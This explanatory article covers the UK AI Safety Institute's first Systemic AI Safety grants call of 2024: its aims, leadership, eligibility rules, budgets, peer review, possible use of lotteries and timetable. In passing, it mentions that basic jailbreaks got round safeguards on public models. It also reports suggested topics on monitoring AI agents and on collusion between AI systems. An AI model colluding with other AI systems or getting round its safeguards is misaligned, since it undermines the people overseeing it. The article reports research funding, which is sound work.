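# The First Call of the UK AI Safety Institute's Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants

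## What was the call for, and who ran it?

The Systemic AI Safety Grants are a UK government programme that funds research on how to protect society from the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as people and organisations use it. The UK AI Safety Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ran the programme. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It opened the first call for applications on 15 October 2024, offering up to £200,000 each to about 20 one-year projects. This was the first grant scheme the institute delivered, according to its grants page.

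### The institute in 2024

Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had begun to assemble that summer. At the summit, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the institute took on this testing for the UK. In *Third progress report* (2024), Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and the institute's chair, wrote that it would test how much a model helps someone mount a chemical, biological or cyber attack, how it affects its users and society, what it can do when it acts semi-autonomously, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

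By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In April they had tested publicly available language models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on them. The institute had also made Inspect, its software for running such tests, publicly available, and it provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk. Hogarth reported this in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), where he called building the capacity to assess AI risks empirically the institute's "core work". The grants therefore extended the institute's work from testing models to a subject that was largely new to it.

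DSIT renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, after the call had closed. The department said the new name reflected a focus on serious AI risks with security implications, according to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT and move AI policy and engagement with the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

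### Systemic safety and model safety

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of questions and answers for applicants, distinguishes systemic AI safety from model safety. Systemic AI safety aims to protect societies and their key infrastructure from the present and future risks of deploying AI. Model safety aims to make the AI models themselves safer, for example by testing them for harmful capabilities and developing technical fixes.

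A model-safety researcher might try to stop an image generator from producing fake images. When the government announced the programme, its example of a suitable proposal was instead to curb their spread by intervening on the platforms that carry them. In its October launch post, the AI Security Institute made the same distinction using cyber security. Its existing tests measured how much a model could help with an attack. Systemic research would look at how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to reduce that vulnerability, which might include using AI for defence.

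Some of the risks on the institute's list would be hard to find by testing one model at a time. The institute wanted to know what happens when different models, possibly working as agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), interact outside the laboratory. It also asked what could go wrong when schools, hospitals and financial firms build the most capable AI into their work. Answering that question requires knowledge of how these organisations run as well as of AI.

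The grants partly overlapped with the institute's testing programme, which already included "societal impacts" as one of its four subjects. A study of how chatbots affect their users could plausibly fall under either. The difference was mostly in where the research started. An evaluation of societal impact starts from a model and measures its effects, whereas for the grants the institute asked researchers to start from a societal system, find out where it was vulnerable, and test ways to make it more resilient. The institute kept the scope "deliberately broad", covering the economy, critical national infrastructure, and sectors including education, media, law and health, with a horizon of two to five years.

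### Why pay outsiders to do it?

Hogarth had given the basic argument in May 2024, a day or so before the programme became public. He wrote in the same progress report that many of the risks from AI would come from the use of a model in a particular context rather than from the model itself. Testing can establish whether a model has a dangerous capability, but not whether society could withstand the consequences.

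In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the guidance page that first described the scheme, the AI Safety Institute also said it wanted to start the research before developers built and deployed more advanced models. By October it had stated its underlying assumption that models would become more capable, more personalised and more interconnected, and that many sectors might adopt them much more widely within two to five years.

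The AI Safety Institute sought outside researchers to fill gaps in its own knowledge. It told applicants that it hoped to "crowdsource" ideas from academics, civil society and entrepreneurs about which problems AI would cause for societal systems, how to measure them, how to intervene, and which interventions to prioritise. This was close to asking applicants to write the research agenda. The institute also said it hoped to fund groups "we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". That seems a sensible admission, since it had recruited its team largely to test models and was unlikely to have many staff who understood both AI and, say, the running of an electricity network.

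The institute's launch post gave three goals for the first phase: to gain an initial understanding of the risks of deploying frontier AI (the most advanced systems at the time) in key sectors, to widen the community of researchers working on these risks, and to list promising mitigations to promote in later phases. The institute also hoped that closer contact between researchers and officials would let governments adopt new tools quickly.

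### Two governments, two ways of selling it

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary in the Conservative government, announced the programme on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea. It was worth up to £8.5 million. In the UK government's press release, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, Donelan presented the programme as the next step after model testing. She said that evaluation systems were now in place and that "Phase 2" of her plan had to be about "making AI safe across the whole of society". Her Phase 2 differs from the programme's own Phase 2, which was a later round of larger awards. The release emphasised how institutions, systems and infrastructure could adapt to the changes that AI was bringing about.

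According to the guidance page published the same day, the institute would "shortly" invite proposals, but applications opened nearly five months later. In the meantime, Labour won the general election in July 2024 and Peter Kyle replaced Donelan. The government did not explain the gap when it opened the call.

Kyle made a different case for the same scheme. In the UK government's launch announcement of 15 October, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, he said his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country" to start growth and improve public services. Public trust was central to that plan, and the grants were meant to help earn it by funding research on AI's risks. Ministers in May had treated the spread of AI as a fact to which society must adjust, whereas Kyle treated it as a goal that safety research would help achieve.

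As far as the published documents show, the change of government altered the public argument for the programme but not its research aims. Even the argument changed only in part. The May release also mentioned higher productivity and "pro-innovation" regulation, and in both months the government led with deepfakes and cyber attacks. The October announcement added the worry that AI systems might fail unexpectedly, for example in the financial sector, and mentioned a promised law for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The plan for about 20 exploratory grants and the aim of building a research community stayed the same. The argument and the aims are visibly separate in the institute's launch post, where a paragraph on public confidence and long-term growth, almost word for word from the ministerial announcement, sits just above a definition of systemic AI safety that mentions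 neither.

### Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield

According to the May press release, Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield would lead the programme. Avin would join the institute on temporary secondment from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where he was a researcher. Summerfield was already a research director at the institute. CSER announced the arrangement in the same terms. The notes to the release say that Avin "will lead the grants programme" and don't mention Summerfield, so most likely Avin ran it and Summerfield was the senior colleague who shared responsibility for it.

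Avin came from the part of academia that studies risks to humanity as a whole. He was co-lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which a short University of Cambridge biography, *Shahar Avin*, describes as influential. He had also worked at Google and in start-ups in Israel and Britain. His doctoral thesis, according to his CSER profile, *Shahar Avin*, was on the rational allocation of public money to research projects, which few heads of grant programmes have studied. He is now an Assistant Research Professor at CSER, according to his current Cambridge staff page, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Shahar Avin*.

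Summerfield is Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience at Oxford and wrote *Natural General Intelligence* (2022), on how understanding the brain can help people build AI. His college, Wadham, announced his appointment in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (January 2024). His Oxford group studies how people learn and make decisions, using neural networks both as theories of human thinking and as tools, for instance to help people cooperate and find agreement (University of Oxford, *Christopher Summerfield*). He had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, and Hogarth said the institute had hired him to lead its work on societal impacts. This background suited him to be research director of a programme on how society copes with AI.

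He still held both jobs in June 2026. The AI Security Institute's *About* page listed him as research director, and he gave both Oxford and the institute as his affiliations in a paper from that month. The paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The institute's top management has since changed, and Henry de Zoete became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

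### Who did what

The institute ran the call with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most of the government's research money, so it did not have to build its own system for awarding grants. The two were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds engineering and physical science, and Innovate UK, which funds innovation by businesses. Involving both made sense because the call was open to universities and companies.

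EPSRC and Innovate UK administered the peer review and the award process on the institute's behalf. Reviewers from outside UKRI and the institute assessed the proposals in the first stage, and an expert panel then made recommendations on the shortlist. The institute kept the final decision. It told applicants that it would choose on the basis of the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives", so it could depart from the panel's order if, for example, the best-rated proposals all dealt with the same sector. Programme officers from the institute and EPSRC would stay in regular contact with the researchers once the projects were running.

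In May the government had said it would deliver the programme with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Helen Margetts, who directed the Turing Institute's public policy programme, said in the press release that she and her colleagues were delighted to be part of it. But the launch announcement in October names only EPSRC and Innovate UK as partners, and so does *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's entry for the call on the government's grants website. The AI Safety Institute gave the same two names when it answered a question about who was helping it deliver the competition. In its launch post it thanked UKRI and "multiple external researchers" for contributions and advice. Turing staff may have been among those researchers, but that would be a much smaller role than the partnership announced in May.

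In May the institute also said that it would collaborate on the programme with other countries' AI safety institutes, and the press release included a statement from a Canadian minister, François-Philippe Champagne. None of the October documents mentions a role for those institutes in running the call or choosing the projects. Teams with a British leader could still bring in partners from abroad for individual projects.

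## What did the grants offer, and who could apply?

The institute planned to award about 20 one-year seed grants, which are small sums for testing an idea before anyone funds a larger project. The UK government put the cost of this first phase at £4 million, enough for exactly 20 awards at the £200,000 maximum. That left £4.5 million of the programme's £8.5 million for later phases, and ministers said only that it would become available "in due course".

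Grantees would also get computing resources "where needed", ongoing support, and access to experts on AI and on particular sectors, according to the AI Safety Institute's summary of the call. In May, the institute had said it expected to provide computing, without that qualification. In guidance published that month, it also promised regular meetings with officials, who would introduce grantees to people inside and outside government. Those introductions may have been more useful than the computing to a team hoping to change how a regulator or a hospital works.

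### Which problems counted

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) published a list of suggested topics alongside the call. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses AI-generated misinformation to explain which projects were in scope. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) to make its outputs more factual was out of scope, but finding ways to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, even while AI outputs are often unreliable, was in scope.

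Applicants could still propose highly technical work, including building AI. The list suggested AI tools for screening orders for synthetic DNA and for detecting cyber attacks. The boundary was blurred in places. One suggested question was how a model's awareness of its own situation, or its ability to modify itself, affects the way agents deal with each other, which would be hard to answer without studying the models closely.

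The two-to-five-year horizon also limited what projects could assume about AI. The institute accepted a range of views about how AI would develop in that time, and expected models to get better at acting on a user's behalf and at producing audio and video. But it was "less interested" in very advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop. An applicant could therefore write a good proposal without taking a position on when, or whether, AI would surpass humans.

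The institute grouped its suggestions under fifteen headings, of which five applied across society and ten covered particular sectors, from education and law to food, water and energy. Under infrastructure for AI agents, it asked how to give agents identifiers, monitor them in real time and log what they do. It also asked which threats from agents could not be dealt with before a model's release, and how to test theories about collusion between AI systems in different parts of society.

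Insurance was another suggestion. Insurers would have to price harms from AI as different as continuing damage to particular communities and rare but enormous catastrophes. The institute thought that if insurers could describe and price these risks better, insurance might give organisations a reason to become more resilient.

A third topic was over-reliance, where many users or infrastructure companies act on incorrect AI outputs or have no plan in case the AI suddenly stops working. The list also mentioned under-reliance, where people fail to use AI that would help them.

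To show applicants how to set out a problem, the institute gave a worked example about reliance on AI in law and medicine. It expected chatbots to play a growing part in critical legal and medical decisions, while public bodies and industry associations lacked information on how much people used AI for this purpose, a standard measure of how much reliance was appropriate, and scenarios for how wide use would affect the two sectors. Existing tests such as MedQA and LegalBench measured how well a model answered medical or legal questions, but not how people used the answers. A project that filled any of these gaps would have been within scope, and the institute noted that other sectors had the same gaps.

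The call restricted the type of approach but left the subject very open. The institute listed fifteen topics, invited applicants to propose others, and had about 20 awards to make, so it could expect only one or two projects on most topics.

### Who could lead a project

Researchers in any field and at any career stage could apply if their employer was eligible. According to the AI Safety Institute's answers to applicants, a project lead could work for a UK organisation that UKRI already recognised as eligible for its funding, as most universities are. They could also work for a non-academic organisation that could receive UK government subsidies and would provide "an innovation or research environment of international standing". Businesses, civil society organisations and government bodies could all qualify. The condition about international standing is vague, however, and a small charity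 might reasonably have been unsure whether it qualified.

Researchers without an employer of this kind could not apply. In May, the institute had asked only that applicants be "associated with" a host organisation, but by October it required them to be employees of one. An unpaid visiting fellow would probably have met the May condition but not the October one.

Independent researchers in the UK could still take part in one of two lesser roles. A host could pay them as subcontractors to do specific work, or they could be project partners, who contribute money, time or other help and normally receive only minor expenses from the grant.

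Each lead could submit one application and be a co-lead on one other, as long as the two projects together took up no more than a full-time job. The rule for organisations was less clear. The AI Safety Institute said in its notice on the government's grants website that applicants could submit only one bid "as the lead organisation", but it told applicants in its answers to their questions that there was no limit on the number of applications from a host. The looser rule seems to have applied in practice, since Oxford is the first or only organisation named for three of the 20 winning projects in the Institute's award announcement, *Strengthening AI resilience*. A large university that relied on the notice alone might still have held back all but one of its researchers' bids.

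### Partners from abroad

Someone working for an overseas research organisation could be an international co-lead. These co-leads shared in running the project, and the institute expected them to make a major intellectual contribution to its design and conduct. The application had to explain what they would add. An international co-lead could not take over if the UK lead stepped down. No more than 30% of the total cost of the grant could go to international partners.

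This limit was already in use at UKRI. Its *Review of the international co-investigator policy 2023* (2024) describes a 30% cap as the general rule, with exceptions for development aid and for calls with a specific international focus, where UKRI might raise it to 50% or remove it. A higher limit would therefore have had precedents.

Suppose a British university wins £200,000 for a project with a co-lead at a Canadian university. The Canadian share can be at most £60,000, and a second overseas co-lead would have to share that sum. UKRI pays the whole grant to the British university, which passes on the Canadian part. The British university must also check that its partner is eligible and have a suitable collaboration agreement in place by the start of the project. It does not have to prove any of this when it applies, but UKRI can check later as part of its normal funding checks.

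If UKRI's current terms applied in 2024, the £60,000 would not have covered the Canadian university's overheads. Under the January 2026 version of its policy on international co-leads, UKRI pays an overseas partner's justified direct costs in full, including research staff, travel and consumables. It does not normally pay for overheads, such as buildings and administration, or for any item of equipment worth more than £25,000.

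Companies may not have been able to lead projects with overseas co-leads. UKRI's policy excludes Innovate UK, the business funder, and the institute said that anyone leading such a project had to be eligible for EPSRC funding, so the option seems to have been limited to projects led by universities and similar research organisations. The launch announcement did not mention this restriction and said only that projects could include international partners. Subcontracting was not an obvious alternative either, because the institute described subcontractors as coming from "anywhere in the UK".

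### What the £200,000 covered

Applicants initially needed to give only an approximate budget, based on "what you think you need to make your idea work". The institute wanted detailed figures only from those it shortlisted. Eligible costs depended on the type of organisation. For research organisations, UKRI's general guidance includes staff time and travel for the project, but a person's total salary from research council grants may not exceed that of one full-time job.

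UKRI usually pays universities 80% of a project's full economic cost (FEC), and the university covers the rest. The FEC is everything the project costs the university, including a share of buildings, central services and wear on equipment. In its answers to applicants, the institute explicitly applies the 80% rate to two kinds of cost, subcontractors and project partners' minor expenses, such as travel. A £10,000 subcontract would therefore normally bring in £8,000 from the grant. Subsidy law and tax guidance could change the percentage in both cases.

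The institute called the £200,000 the "budget limit", which leaves unclear whether it meant the full cost of a project or the sum that UKRI would pay. Other funders are more exact. Durham University's *Non Exhaustive List of Potential Funding Opportunities* includes a call from another UKRI council, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, for projects with a full economic cost of £300,000 to £1.5 million, of which the council pays 80%.

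For a university project with no overseas partner, the amount UKRI would pay differs by £40,000 between the two readings. If £200,000 was the full cost, UKRI would pay £160,000 and the university would cover the remaining £40,000. If £200,000 was the sum UKRI paid, the project could cost £250,000, and the university would cover the remaining £50,000.

The second reading is more likely. The institute consistently wrote of "grants" of up to £200,000, and a grant is usually the money the recipient gets. The budget also supports this reading, since 20 payments of £200,000 come to the £4 million the government announced for the first phase, while 20 payments of £160,000 come to only £3.2 million. Neither point is conclusive, because the number of awards and the size of each were approximate.

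The answer also affects the limit for overseas partners. UKRI's current policy calculates the 30% from the project's full cost. If £200,000 was the sum paid, and UKRI covered 80% of the British costs and all of the Canadian ones, the full cost of the project in the earlier example could be about £233,000, and the Canadian share could reach almost £70,000. But the institute told applicants that the cap was 30% of "the total cost of the grant", which most simply means £60,000.

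### What grantees had to do in return

Grantees had to send a progress update every quarter, covering their spending and other performance measures agreed with UKRI at the start. They also had to write a final report, attend regular meetings with the institute and EPSRC, present unfinished work to the other teams and take part in workshops. The project officer could suspend payments if the updates were late or poor. Teams had to report immediately if their spending departed from the agreed plan by more than 5% of the year's funding (£10,000 on the largest grant).

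The institute also ruled out extending the project deadline except in exceptional circumstances under the Equality Act, and grantees had to cover any overspending from other sources. A team that needed to recruit someone would therefore lose research time while the job stayed vacant. At least one project, the University of Oxford's *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity*, kept to the planned dates on paper, with a listed term of 5 February 2025 to 5 February 2026.

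These are fairly heavy conditions for a one-year seed grant. When the government announced the programme in May, the institute said that it had designed the process to be "maximally inclusive" and that applying "should be fast and easy", as quoted in Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*. That promise was about applying, and holding a grant took more work. Besides supervision, the meetings served one of the institute's main criteria for the success of Phase 1. The grantees and others were meant to come to share an understanding of systemic AI safety, which they could hardly do without talking to each other.

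Grantees kept the intellectual property in whatever they produced. In exchange, they had to make "every reasonable effort" to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it. UKRI could agree to other terms in writing.

Most academics would have had little reason to object, since they generally want to publish anyway. A start-up that hoped to sell its software had more to lose, yet the institute's launch post, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, encouraged applications from entrepreneurs "pursuing an innovative solution to AI risks". The option of other terms may have helped such a company, or a team that had found a weakness in a power network and did not want to publish it.

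### The case for and against a UK lead

Requiring a UK organisation to lead made it easier for the government to hold someone responsible. UKRI could pay a host that had accepted its terms and leave that host to deal with any partners abroad. The institute could also expect the lead to attend its workshops. Most of the money would stay in the country, in line with the institute's stated hope that the grants would help the UK take "a leading role" in AI. The rule also suited the research, although the institute did not give this as a reason. A project on how AI might fail in the National Health Service or the English courts needs people who know those institutions and can get access to them.

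The eligibility rule mainly disadvantaged researchers abroad who had no British colleague willing to lead. Most of them could probably have found one in an established field, but systemic AI safety was new, and the institute was paying partly to discover who worked on it. Some of the people it most needed may therefore have had no such contacts. The institute described the subject as a "global challenge" for which it wanted expertise from across the world.

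Only two of the 20 winning projects list an overseas organisation. One involved McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the other Queensland University of Technology in Australia. Universities in England led both. These projects show that foreign researchers could take part through a British partner, but not how many never applied because they lacked one.

The government could fund researchers overseas more directly when it chose to. In March 2025, the AI Security Institute opened its Challenge Fund, with the same £200,000 maximum, to academic institutions and non-profits abroad as well as in the UK. So the UK-lead rule seems to have come from running the first call through UKRI, whose standard policy already required a UK lead. Using rules that British universities knew was a reasonable choice for an institute that had never run a grant scheme.

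The employment rule is harder to defend on the same grounds. An independent researcher living in Britain could get to the institute's workshops as easily as a professor could, and the institute had said it wanted to find people it had overlooked. It could have kept a UK host to receive and account for the money, as it proposed in May, without also requiring the host to employ the researcher.

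## How were applications judged, and was the process fast?

In a stage called the sift, outside reviewers cut the applications to a shortlist. The expert panel then made its recommendations. The plan allowed just over ten weeks from the application deadline to the start of the projects.

### From October to February

Applications opened on 15 October 2024 and closed six weeks later, on 26 November. UKRI began recruiting reviewers the day the call opened, through an online survey for volunteers from universities, business and charities. According to the survey page, UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), recruitment closed on 25 November, a day before the application deadline.

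Reviewers had five and a half working days to score the applications, from 9am on Thursday 28 November to noon on Thursday 5 December. Staff had one working day to check any last-minute applications and find reviewers for them.

The AI Safety Institute promised applicants the result of the sift by mid-December. Shortlisted applicants then had until 9 January 2025 to send a detailed budget, information on their partners and whatever else UKRI needed for its checks. The institute warned it would not consider anyone who missed that date. Those three and a half weeks included Christmas and New Year, when most British universities close.

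The panel considered the applications in early January. The institute wrote on the government's grants website that the final decision would be made "by mid January", but the UK government said in its launch announcement that it would confirm the successful applicants at the end of the month. Both could be right if the institute needed two weeks to complete its checks and tell applicants. The planned start was 5 February, so a team that heard at the end of January would have had less than a week to prepare.

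At least one project, at Oxford, formally started on that day. The institute most likely announced the winners at least nine days after the planned start. Its announcement, AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, is undated but uses the name the institute adopted on 14 February 2025. The projects were probably under way by early March, because the institute described them as "currently in the delivery period" on a web page that invited readers to a webinar on 11 March.

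### What the reviewers looked for

The AI Safety Institute set out its instructions in separate guidance for applicants and reviewers, and described the criteria only briefly elsewhere. It told applicants that successful proposals would be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". The government said in its launch announcement that assessors would consider which problems the research could solve and which risks it addressed. According to the award announcement, the panel looked at merit and potential impact.

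None of these summaries includes a scoring scale or the weights for each quality. The weights would have mattered because innovation and feasibility often conflict. A team with a really new idea will find it harder to show that the idea can work within a year.

The institute received more than 300 applications, which more than 150 outside reviewers cut to 82. The panel, led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, assessed this shortlist, and the institute then chose 20 to fund. At most 27% of applicants reached the panel, 24% of those on the shortlist received a grant, and fewer than 7% of all applicants succeeded.

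UKRI expected the sift to take each reviewer about three hours. At that rate, 150 reviewers would have spent 450 hours on 300 applications, or an hour and a half per application. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the published totals for reviewers and applications are minimums and some reviewers will have taken longer than UKRI expected. The institute did not say how many people read each application. If three did, each reviewer would have had six applications to score and half an hour for each.

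In half an hour, a reviewer can recognise a hopeless proposal and probably an outstanding one, but it is much harder in that time to choose between two decent proposals, perhaps one on hospitals and one on telecoms networks, for the last place on a shortlist.

### Choosing by lot

One possible answer to this problem was partial randomisation, which means choosing by lot among applications that reviewers cannot reliably rank. The institute told applicants that it "may use partial randomisation" in the sift because it expected a lot of applications. Suppose reviewers agree that 40 of 300 applications are excellent and 160 are too weak. If the panel has room for 82, the organisers send it the 40 and draw the other 42 by lot from the remaining 100. The panel then decides which of the 82 to fund.

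It is unclear whether the institute used the lottery option. It probably didn't, because the award announcement says that reviewers shortlisted the 82 applications and does not mention a lottery.

Shahar Avin, who most likely ran the programme, had written for years about allocating research money by lottery, and he may well be why the programme had that option. But UKRI also had some experience with lotteries, because one of its councils, the Natural Environment Research Council, had run a small trial before other British funders took up the idea.

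*Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) relied heavily on a study by Nicholas Graves and colleagues of 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. A panel of seven, nine or eleven people had scored each proposal, and the council funded those with the best averages. Graves and colleagues estimated how much these averages depended on chance. For each proposal, they repeatedly drew a new set of scores, the same size as the original, at random from the panel's scores, putting each score back before drawing the next. This gave them a range of averages that the proposal could plausibly have received.

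For 9% of the proposals, the whole range was above the funding line, and for 61% it was below. The remaining 29% could have been either funded or rejected. Avin concluded that peer review already works much like a lottery for the proposals in the middle, except that it costs more and does not look like one. The institute's sift was probably noisier than the Australian panels because its reviewers had so little time.

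Most of the cost of a grant round falls on applicants, who bore 85% of it in the Australian study. In a later survey, Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that applicants to the same council spent 550 working years on proposals for one round in 2012. The researchers found no significant link between extra time spent on a proposal and its chance of success.

Avin therefore suggested asking for short proposals and sorting them into three groups. A funder would fund the proposals that experts knew to be very good (about 10%, going by the Australian figures), reject the 50–60% they knew to be poor, and hold a public lottery for the rest. The lottery would include proposals too unlike past research for anyone to judge, because Avin worried that reviewers undervalue new ideas. Two American scientists, Fang and Casadevall (2016), had made a similar proposal in *Research Funding*. They argued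 that panels cannot accurately pick out the best proposals and that reviewers' biases do more damage when few applicants succeed. That argument applies to the institute's call, which had a success rate under 7%.

A good statistical objection to using a lottery is that even a noisy score contains some information, so the higher-scoring of two proposals is more likely to be the better one, and a lottery discards that information. Avin discussed several replies, which Conall Boyle had first made about selecting people for jobs and schools. Scores may stop predicting success among the better candidates. They may also be biased against unusual ones, in which case the errors do not even out, and a lottery may produce a more varied group.

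The point about bias matters most here, since the institute hoped to fund groups it had overlooked. But the case for a lottery is weaker at a sift than at a final decision. The panel's job was to examine promising applications more closely, and a lottery would have kept some of them from reaching it. A lottery would have helped only if the panel had no time to consider all the borderline cases.

Avin's case for lotteries was mainly about basic research. He excluded projects that must answer a set question in a short time, except where a lottery might save time in choosing between proposals of nearly equal merit. The institute wanted practical results within a year, which brings its call close to the kind of project he excluded. But it was also asking open questions in a new field, where reviewers had few past projects to compare with the proposals.

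### What happened when funders tried it

*Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) traces funders' use of lotteries to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which began its Explorer Grants in 2013. It also describes two schemes that followed in 2017, one in New Zealand and one at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. All three aimed to encourage new ideas.

The largest British trial is at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked applications for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, against a quality standard, and a lottery has chosen the winners from those that pass. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applicants pass. After the change, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage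 rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners. The share of awards to independent researchers and to institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%.

The number of applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100. The lottery seems to have caused much of the rise. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships before and after the change, and found that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. (Emond works for the academy.)

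A funder that wants to reduce its reviewers' workload might not welcome a 70% increase in applications. With that increase, the academy saves its Fellows time only if the quality check takes less than about three-fifths as long per application as the old assessment did. The academy said three years was too short to tell whether the lottery leads to better or worse research, and extended the trial to 2028.

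Applicants mostly seem to accept lotteries. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* reports a survey of applicants to the New Zealand council, in which 63% supported random selection and 25% opposed it. Support was higher among those who had won. The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that unsuccessful applicants liked being able to tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and only lost the draw. A reader commented on the article that the scheme made "a mockery of the hard work" of applicants.

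Funders can also use lotteries to measure the effect of their grants, because the winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used the New Zealand lottery this way to compare the output of 88 researchers. The institute could not have made as clean a comparison, because its panel would have chosen the winners from any shortlist the lottery produced.

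### Asking applicants to review each other

UKRI has since tried another way to relieve overloaded reviewers: distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. In a 2026 funding call, *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review*, each team must review six to ten applications in four weeks. UKRI rejects the application of any team that fails to do so without good reason.

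Applicants review other teams' applications, so they might mark down their rivals. UKRI therefore divides the applications into two pools, each with its own ranking, and has teams review only applications from the other pool, so that a low mark cannot improve the reviewer's own position. UKRI also makes sure that no two teams review each other, and moderators look for unjustified low scores.

This produces far more reviews than the institute could have obtained from volunteers. Eight reviews for each of 300 applications would be 2,400 reviews, and 450 hours of volunteers' time would allow about 11 minutes per review. It also saves the time spent finding reviewers. In an earlier UKRI pilot, it cut the wait between deadline and decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The institute had already avoided some of that delay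 by recruiting its reviewers while applicants were still writing, and four weeks of reviewing would not have fit its timetable, which allowed one week.

### Was it fast?

In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute called the scheme "Systemic AI safety fast grants". By October it had dropped "fast" from the title. It never defined the word, though it had promised in May that applying would be fast and easy.

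The name recalls Fast Grants, a private scheme that the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped to set up in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research. It offered $10,000 to $500,000 and promised a decision in under 48 hours, according to the University of Guelph's *Fast Grants for COVID-19 Science*. Applicants had to be leading an academic project that was already under way and could help with the pandemic within six months. The form was meant to take half an hour, according to The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*.

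In a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, the founders say that twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications, or about 300 each. The institute had about two applications per reviewer. At least three people read every application that Fast Grants funded, but they did not have to agree, because the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. The first grants went out within 48 hours, and later rounds took two weeks.

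Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% of surveyed recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. These figures suggest that quick decisions need not waste money, although recipients are likely to speak well of grants they received.

Governments can move quickly too. Two US National Science Foundation (NSF) schemes, one for urgent research and one for early exploratory research, usually get money to researchers in less than a month. A typical federal science grant takes nine to twelve months. The NSF can move this fast because Congress lets it skip peer review for these schemes, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the NSF moved faster than the NIH*.

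The institute was much slower than any of these, but fast for a British public funder using peer review. It planned to decide 50 to 66 days after the deadline, depending on whether it did so in mid-January or at the end of the month. UKRI's median time in 2025–26 was 127 days for calls on a set subject and 194.5 days for proposals on subjects researchers chose themselves, according to Wonkhe's *UKRI's new strategy*. UKRI now hopes to cut these to 60 and 90 days within five years, the first of which roughly matches the institute's 2024 timetable.

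The comparison slightly favours the institute because it sets a plan against actual results, and small grants against larger ones. UKRI's average competitive grant was worth £0.5 million in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation providing support through grants* (2025). But small grants are not always quick. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) allowed up to 161 days between deadline and results, although its grants were a twentieth the size of the institute's and a lottery made the final choice.

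The programme looks slow when measured from its announcement, because projects were due to start 259 days (more than eight months) after ministers unveiled the scheme in Seoul. Applications opened 146 days after the announcement and closed 42 days later, which left only 71 days between the deadline and the planned start.

### How the institute saved time, and at what cost

Asking for rough budgets was probably the best time-saving measure, because it spared more than 200 unsuccessful teams, and their universities' finance staff, from working out detailed costs. Herbert and colleagues had recommended this approach, in which funders ask for more information at each stage, after their Australian survey. The one-week sift saved the institute time and was possible only because UKRI had reviewers ready when the deadline passed.

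The six-week window for applications was reasonable, especially after nearly five months' notice. By contrast, universities effectively had three days to bid for up to £1.5 million in one UKRI call in 2026. In Times Higher Education's *UKRI's three-day research grant call 'unfair on applicants'*, a former head of strategy at UKRI called this a problem of both quality and equality.

The institute's timetable carried more risk after the deadline than before it. Applicants could not correct a mistake once they had submitted, and the timetable gave them no chance to answer a reviewer who had misunderstood them. UKRI had one working day between the deadline and the start of scoring, which left little time to find the right reviewer for a late proposal on an unusual subject. That would have been worst for the unfamiliar groups the institute hoped to discover.

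A longer sift would have reduced these risks, and two more weeks would have added only about 5% to the time between the announcement in Seoul and the start of the projects.

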